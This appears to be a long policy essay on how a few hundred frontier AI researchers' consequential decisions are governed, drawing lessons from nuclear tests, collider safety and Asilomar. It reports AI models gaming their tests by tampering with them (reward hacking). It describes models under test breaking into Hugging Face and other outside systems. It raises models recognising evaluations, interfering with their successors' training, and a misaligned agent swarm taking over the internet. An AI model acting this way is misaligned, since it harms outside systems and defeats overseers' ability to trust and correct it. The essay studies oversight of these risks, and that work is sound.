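# Governing the consequential decisions of a few hundred frontier AI researchers

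## Which decisions frontier AI researchers make, and why so few people make them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. At each, a fairly small number of researchers and executives decide how large the next model will be, which behaviour its training will reward, what it can connect to during training, and when other people may use it. Some of these decisions are consequential, meaning that they have large effects on outsiders and are hard to reverse.

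Small communities of nuclear physicists, geneticists, virologists, cryptographers, spaceflight engineers and central bankers have also controlled work that could help or hurt millions of people who had no part in it. Their records differ considerably and are some of the best evidence on how to govern such a group. Applying that evidence to AI requires knowing what frontier researchers decide and who could overrule them.

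### From pretraining to release

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model. Its first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. The key decision at this stage is whether to start and how large to make the run, which depends largely on money and chips. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) noted that training a single model can cost more than $100 million, and costs have kept growing. Researchers can use smaller runs to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do.

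In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score. Suppose the task is to repair software, and the score is the share of automatic tests that the repaired software passes. The model can raise its score by making the repair or by tampering with the tests. If the scoring program doesn't detect the tampering, training will strengthen the habit, which researchers call reward hacking. Choosing what to reward therefore helps determine how the finished model will behave. Researchers make these choices piecemeal, across many tasks and scoring rules that few executives are likely to read.

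Someone must also decide what the model can reach while it learns. If a task involves running code, the computer that runs it may or may not have internet access. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A network setting, which can look like a detail for engineers, helped determine whether the models' misbehaviour harmed outsiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran with no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

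Testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Much of it concerns capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Automated tests with preset marks come first. People then make the final judgment on all the evidence, because any one test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A more skilled user with better tools may get more out of it than the testers did. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after people had weighed the evidence for more than three weeks, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. This meant that, with the right tools and access,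 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Staff at AI companies often use a model before its public release, much of the time to build the next one. The company must decide how widely to use it and with what permissions, and outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the risk that an AI system used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Under the same policy, if Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may learn of such a model some weeks after the company starts using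 it.

The most visible decision is how openly to release a model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict or withdraw it later. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Safety policies focused mainly on release, but in 2026 they began to shift toward earlier stages of development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies mostly to deployments, though it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, meaning a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe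 enough for a stated use, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. The shift still matters because it places the important decision during training, when only insiders are present.

### Who signs off

At a typical lab, a researcher proposes a change and tests it at small scale. A research lead decides which changes get computing time and which go into the next big training run. A safety committee reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities. The chief executive makes the final decision, and the board oversees the chief executive. Published policies cover the higher levels of this process in detail but hardly cover the lower levels, where people choose most of what a model will be rewarded for.

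OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results under the Preparedness Framework, judges whether safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. It also rules on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and makes every final decision, with or without the group's participation. The framework explicitly gives the group no power to "filibuster", so it cannot block anything. A committee of the board can demand reports and, where necessary, the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary an oversight role and requires a written justification for each risk the company accepts.

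Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar but differs in its details. Staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, are normally told afterwards. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because any lab can make that argument, and it becomes more persuasive as other labs behave worse.

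Stopping a job need not require the same seniority as starting one. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff far below the chief executive can therefore pause a job, but whether it resumes, and under what conditions, is a separate decision.

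### Leverage and authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which a chief executive, a board or a legislature may hold. Technical leverage is the power that comes from being one of the few people who can do, stop or understand a piece of work. A chief executive can order a training run but usually couldn't carry it out, and the reverse is true of a senior researcher.

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that star researchers are so scarce that losing them could kill a lab. They can therefore press for changes that employees elsewhere in the technology industry could not, and can even get a dismissed chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave together. Labs' spending is consistent with this argument. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that labs training frontier models spend about 29 to 49 percent of their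 total costs on labour, a large share for a business that also spends heavily on chips. Labs also pay heavily to keep staff. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's counteroffers to staff a rival start-up was trying to recruit reached more than $2 million in retention bonuses, plus $20 million or more in extra equity.

The same essay concedes the main objection, that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model, because a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and the company's leaders control that budget. Researchers who quit keep their skills but lose access to the company's chips. The Chinese labs show how much this matters, since they have able researchers but far less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.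 Contracts also weaken the threat to leave. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to clauses that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, during which they receive full pay but have no work.

Another drawback of leaving to influence a decision is that a researcher can do it only once and has no say afterward. The effect is also hard to trace. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted in September 2026 that several chief executives called for a slowdown soon after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned. The timing suggests that the resignation may have influenced them, but doesn't establish that it did.

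Executives have authority over the people who estimate the risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody seems to have doubted that management was entitled to reorganise the team. Anthropic partly offsets this kind of authority by sharing final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who have no vote but can object if they think the public version leaves out something important.

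### How many people

The figure of "a few hundred" is often cited but poorly supported. Euronews (2026) put the number of people able to build frontier systems at scale at perhaps only a few hundred, and gave no method. The Brookings essay gives a lower number, perhaps 100 people worldwide with the skill to build a leading model, but that number is secondhand. An unnamed technologist told it to an investor, who repeated it in print and added that it had since grown. Eight people who spoke to Reuters in 2025, for a story that Gulf Times reprinted, put the elite group at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Efrati gave no number in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI*, but described a group that would barely fit on the bleachers of a high school gym.

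These figures count different groups of people. Fewer people could lead the building of a leading model from scratch than could improve one part of it, and both groups are smaller than the staff whose work a large training run depends on. 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That number is above the top of the Reuters range but consistent with it, because nobody assumes that every signatory could build a model.

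Pay is better documented than headcount, and it suggests that these researchers are scarce. Some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, according to Fortune. That is about 18 times the average for top engineers at big technology companies, which the Reuters story gave as $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* recounts a Wall Street Journal report of a package at Meta with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, which the researcher turned down at first. But we can't infer the number of researchers from these figures, because high pay reflects how rich the companies are as well as how rare they think the skill is, and a company may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor.

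The number of people with serious technical leverage probably lies between several dozen and the low thousands, and "a few hundred" is a fair label for a range that wide. The number could change soon as AI systems take over more of the research. Far fewer people hold formal authority. One person holds the final decision at OpenAI, and two share it at Anthropic. If other frontier labs are similar, perhaps a dozen or so people in total can approve a frontier training run.

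### A test for decisions that need special governance

Labs make thousands of decisions a week, and it would be absurd to send them all to a regulator. Four conditions pick out the ones that need more than ordinary management:

1. The decision could have large effects on people outside the company.
2. It is difficult to reverse.
3. Insiders hold the knowledge needed to judge it.
4. Few people are able to stop it.

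All four have to be present, because if one is missing, a familiar remedy usually exists. If the effects stay inside the company, its owners and staff can bear them. If the decision is easy to reverse, people can use trial and error. If outsiders understand the decision as well as insiders do, as with a bridge or a dam, an ordinary permit system can handle it. And if many independent people can each stop the decision, a bad one goes ahead only if none of them does.

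OpenAI uses two thresholds for large harm. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document it wrote for Californian and European law includes harm from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Either threshold works for the clear case that follows.

In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold, and the decision to start it met all four conditions. The effects could be large, because OpenAI already suspected that one of its models could break into well-protected systems, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. The decision could also be hard to reverse. Stopping the machines ends a run, but it doesn't undo a break-in or recover weights that a thief has copied, and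 a company that has spent heavily on a model will find reasons to use it. OpenAI's own criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely include harm that is immediate or that no feasible measure could remedy. OpenAI held the test results and monitoring records, and the public knew the run was on hold because the company chose to announce it. The final decision belonged to the chief executive, subject to the board.

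An engineer's decision to store a model's numbers at lower precision, so that it runs on less memory, meets half the test because only insiders understand the change and perhaps two people could stop it. It fails the other half because its effect on outsiders is a slightly cheaper service, and the engineer can restore the old version within hours. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, a compressed or lightly modified version of a model that fell short of the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly.

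That last proviso matters because efficiency improvements multiply. In an example that Anthropic uses to define a doubling in the pace of progress, tripling computing power and tripling algorithmic efficiency together increase effective scale ninefold. A long run of small savings in training can therefore count for as much as tripling the chips, even though no single saving would have met the test. A lab that applies the test only to individual decisions can cross a threshold without making any decision that looked important. Applying the test to the accumulated change since the last review as well would fix this.

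### Questions for the historical cases

Other expert groups have faced decisions that met or nearly met these four conditions. Each case raises four questions. Did the restraint hold, or did people break it or quietly work around it? Was the experts' judgment of risk sound, given what they could have known at the time? Could outsiders change the decision, or only hear about it? Did the people affected accept it? The last question is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they disagree with it. A lack of objections doesn't establish legitimacy, because people can't object to a decision they have never heard of.

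Scientists can restrain their own research without giving outsiders much say in it. In the mid-1970s molecular biologists deferred certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. According to Sundaram's *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), colleagues kept to the deferral as far as anyone can know, and the rules became the basis for much later regulation. But outsiders had very little chance to change anything, since the meeting brought together some 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist, and left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda.

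Asilomar also illustrates a problem with the evidence as a whole. It is the standard example of scientists governing themselves, and people have called for an "Asilomar moment" in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI. Sundaram takes this fame as a sign of how poorly we understand good self-governance, and argues that it draws attention away from less visible means of steering research, such as training and the culture of a field. Famous cases are also a biased sample, so they cannot give us a success rate. Episodes become famous because somebody held back conspicuously or something went badly wrong, while laboratories that quietly dropped a dangerous idea, or went ahead and were lucky, left no record. Among the famous cases, those of restraint tend to be ones where scientists had little to lose, because that is when they hold back most readily. The biologists of the 1970s gave up some months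 of work, and no rival company was about to take their market. A well-documented case can still show, step by step, how a particular arrangement worked or broke down, and which of its supporting conditions a frontier lab has or lacks.

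## Estimating a risk that only insiders can calculate

Before a group can decide whether to hold back, someone has to estimate the danger, and often the only people who can are the ones who want to go ahead. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, were in this position when they had to estimate, among other dangers, the risk that their work would end life on Earth.

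### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Light nuclei fuse if they collide fast enough, and fusion releases energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the nearby air fuse, and the heat did the same in the next layer, the reaction could spread around the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe dismissed the idea almost at once. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly told Robert Oppenheimer that even the slightest chance of such a catastrophe should stop all work on the bomb.

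Teller and Emil Konopinski studied the question during the war. People usually cite their calculation in report LA-602, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test, Trinity. LA-602 therefore can't have been the basis for approving the test, though their wartime reasoning was probably similar.

Burning spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss is radiation, which hot electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the gain and the loss at each temperature, and where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the burning more likely to spread. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so in one version they assumed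 a reaction whenever two nuclei touched.

Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin was thin at the highest, where losses were less than three times the gains. But a bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, even if all its energy went into heating that air. A growing fireball would also have lost energy through Compton scattering, in which electrons pass energy to light.

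The three physicists nevertheless could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had already written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions in 1945 had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier uncertainty look large. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed the wartime physicists' conclusion. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

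The best-known figure for the risk is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Many later writers have repeated this as the physicists' estimate. But LA-602 gives no probability, only a ratio of energy losses to gains, and Bethe maintained that the physics ruled the event out. It is hard to see how anyone could have derived odds of three in a million from that ratio. The figure may have been a limit that Compton set, which Buck or her readers mistook for a result.

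All the checks on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere took place inside the Manhattan Project. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew this was impossible when Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the Trinity test. Yet when James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he first thought the atmosphere had ignited. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had ever raised the question with civilian authorities.

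Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, came closest to mounting an outside challenge. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe, worried that a planned underwater test could ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that people would turn against science if they later learned that the assurances had rested on flimsy evidence. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

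### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced LA-602, had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, usually cited as about 6, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

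The designers expected lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, to contribute almost nothing. They had overlooked a reaction in which fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fed more fusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats this as a failure of the model rather than the theory, since the designers understood the physics well but applied it to too short a list of reactions.

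LA-602 depended on a similar list. An error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of about two and a half, could have used up most or all of the energy margin at the highest temperatures. The conclusion was still protected because no bomb could heat nearly enough air and because LA-602 exaggerated every danger that was uncertain. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so their best guess had no such safety margin.

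### Who assessed CERN's collider

Half a century later, particle physicists faced similar questions about their colliders, this time from outsiders. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at energies no earlier machine had reached. Critics feared it would make tiny black holes that would grow and consume the Earth, and some critics went to court.

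CERN asked a group of five physicists, most of them on its own staff, to assess the danger, and a committee of outside physicists endorsed their report in 2008. On black holes, the group drew on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which made three arguments for safety. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately. Second, any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and charged black holes from those collisions would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies, which are still here. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers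 can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability and wrote only that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk in which Mangano put the probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>.

One objection is that the assessors belonged to a community that badly wanted the machine to run. Mangano worked at CERN, served on the safety group and wrote the paper it relied on. Ord and colleagues point out that people who want a particular answer, whether they are protesters or advocates, tend to build models that reach it. But hardly anyone outside particle physics could have done the work. The argument was also public and relied partly on astronomical observations that CERN did not control. The assessors' interest was a good reason to ask a second team to attack the argument, but only a weak reason to think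 it false.

Unbiased authors can also make flawed arguments. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a smaller collider, physicists had calculated that the yearly risk of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. They too relied on the survival of planets and stars despite cosmic rays. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so we would find ourselves on one even if planets were often destroyed. The flaw was serious, but the corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year.

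### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord and colleagues turned this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The assessors can calculate only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. People who have to live with the decision need P(X), the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

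Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds slightly under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

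One could object that both added numbers are guesses, though there is some evidence for the chance of a flaw. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals receive, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even if each of the roughly 30 steps in the Brookhaven argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

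The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. If it is one in ten, the total rises to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the collider. They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. A reported risk that is already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

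Their paper is less convincing where it implies that a collider with a possibly flawed safety argument needs much more analysis before it runs. Most flaws in an argument leave its conclusion true, as at Brookhaven, though nobody can say how often. But the formula is a good check on very small numbers. If the argument for CERN's collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, Mangano's figure could be the true risk only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10<sup>-36</sup>, and no one has offered an argument for that. The formula also shows why Giddings and Mangano were right to use several arguments. A second argument reduces the risk of error if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

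### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July, including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". In between, Anthropic had rated the risk from a model called Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Readers can see that the estimated risk rose but not by how much, because "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

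The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, that existing safeguards would probably or possibly prevent catastrophic harm, and that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

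Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to justify "very unlikely". That is reasonable if they can fail independently, as the arguments about black holes mostly could. But if models can tell when someone is testing them, that could weaken several kinds of evidence at once, because good behaviour in tests would mean less for both the current models and the earlier ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

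METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards or Anthropic's training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

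This was a fairly light review. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that the company has since promised to embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

METR's agreement was therefore less reassuring than it may sound. It depended mostly on what the models are able to do, which is the main subject of only one of Anthropic's eight claims. That claim also weakens fastest as models improve. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, they were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and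 on information from Anthropic.

METR had found similar problems in Anthropic's assessments of the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access by then, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it said could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

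Two episodes from 2026 suggest how often such arguments have flaws. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models helping people to build biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters did not run on 133 million contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the company then retroactively raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. As with Castle Bravo, the assessors had an incomplete picture. They knew how the filters worked but did not fully know where they were running.

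In the other episode, models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the company had missed a set of transcripts and found them only while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict that observation, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months.

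### Whether anyone can calculate AI risk

The physicists had advantages that AI researchers lack. They understood the laws governing energy loss in hot air well, and nitrogen doesn't change from year to year. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like those in the collider many times. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what aims a model will learn from its training, and each new model is partly unlike earlier ones. A model, unlike a nitrogen nucleus, may also behave differently because it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test.

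*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that estimating AI risk differs only in degree from estimating risk in engineering. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks routinely have to derive rough probabilities from expert judgment. This is a good reason not to wait for precise numbers before acting. But the difference is still very large, and it limits how small a risk anyone can credibly claim.

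Researchers can measure some parts of the problem. If a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without trying to break out, they can be 95 percent confident that it would try in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. That holds only if later runs resemble the tests, and they may not if a later model is more capable or if the model recognises the tests. Researchers still have to judge how far to trust the measurements.

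The flawed-argument formula can still help, though its inputs are less reassuring here than for a collider. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means 1 in 10,000, that the argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the stated risk. If the stated risk were 10 percent, allowing for error would matter far less, and the disagreement would be about the main estimate.

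Some insiders do give numbers of that size, though for a different question. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one such estimate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Neither statement contradicts a "low" rating for the models of mid-July, because both are about AI that did not yet exist. But a reader who sees only the rating could easily mistake it for a judgment about where AI is heading.

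### What to ask of an estimate

Assessors should first state which harm they are estimating, from which models, in which uses and by what date. They should give a range of probabilities, or at least say what range "low" covers, so that readers can compare reports. They should set out the argument in steps and show which steps depend on the same assumption. They should also say how likely they think the argument is to be wrong, what the risk would be if it is, and which new model or finding would make the estimate out of date.

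Where possible, the same method should also predict smaller and more frequent failures, as Ord and colleagues recommend, because people can check those predictions. For example, a method that claims to bound the risk of an AI catastrophe should also give some estimate of how often models break into outside systems during tests. Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting the work between a team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a team that tries to demonstrate a danger, and having each criticise the other. At a frontier lab, some of the second team should come from outside, since everyone inside has a stake in the company.

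An estimate is suspect if the stated risk is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument, or if everyone who calculated it gains from a reassuring answer. It is also suspect if it relies on tests that the model has outgrown, or if outsiders cannot see the decisive evidence. Reviewers who accept the conclusion but not the reasons for it are another bad sign, because they may not agree with the same conclusion about the next model. If the assessors found their past mistakes by accident, as Anthropic did with the January break-in, there are probably others that nobody has found yet.

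## Pausing one's own work and setting conditions for resuming

When experts can't estimate a danger well enough to know whether to go ahead, they can stop until they know more. A voluntary pause is easy to start but hard to end, because someone has to decide what would make the work safe to resume and whether that has happened. Molecular biologists had to settle both questions in 1974 and 1975, as did OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when each paused some of its training.

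### The experiments that Berg asked others to defer

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to see whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, and a survey had found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated.

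Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the objections to a workshop that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Berg's, described the plan. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, then telephoned Berg, worried that the combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and could carry tumour genes from person to person. Laboratory habits made an escape plausible. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, worked with viruses on open benches, and drew cultures into pipettes by mouth with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

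Berg asked other colleagues what they thought. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg's laboratory made the combined DNA in 1972, but he decided not to put it into *E. coli*.

That was enough while few laboratories could do such work. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method, which could join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

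In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment while other genetic research continued. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, since it might contain stretches of tumour virus DNA.

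The deferral was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. Berg's group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. The signatories were leaders of the field, including Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had more to gain from the new method than almost anyone.

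### Agreement at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and many came from abroad. Some lawyers, journalists and government officials also attended. Berg organised the meeting with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. They put science on the programme as well as safety, partly because they thought a meeting about risk alone would bore the participants.

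The scientists disagreed about the size of the risk and had almost no data to settle the question. Few were experts in infectious disease. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but no longer thought the restrictions were justified. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any guidelines would become law. Brenner wanted strong precautions and urged his colleagues to engineer bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could be liable if an experiment hurt someone.

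The organisers worked through the night on a statement and presented it the next morning. By noon a large majority had accepted it. Grace names Watson, Lederberg and Cohen among those who voted against it.

The statement could win a majority because it didn't require the scientists to agree on whether the research was safe. It sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of precaution, so most of them could resume work under some conditions. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those using DNA from the most dangerous germs.

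### Matching containment to risk

The statement combined two types of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms in the room, with measures ranging from ordinary careful technique to sealed cabinets and airlocks. Biological containment uses organisms too weak to survive outside it.

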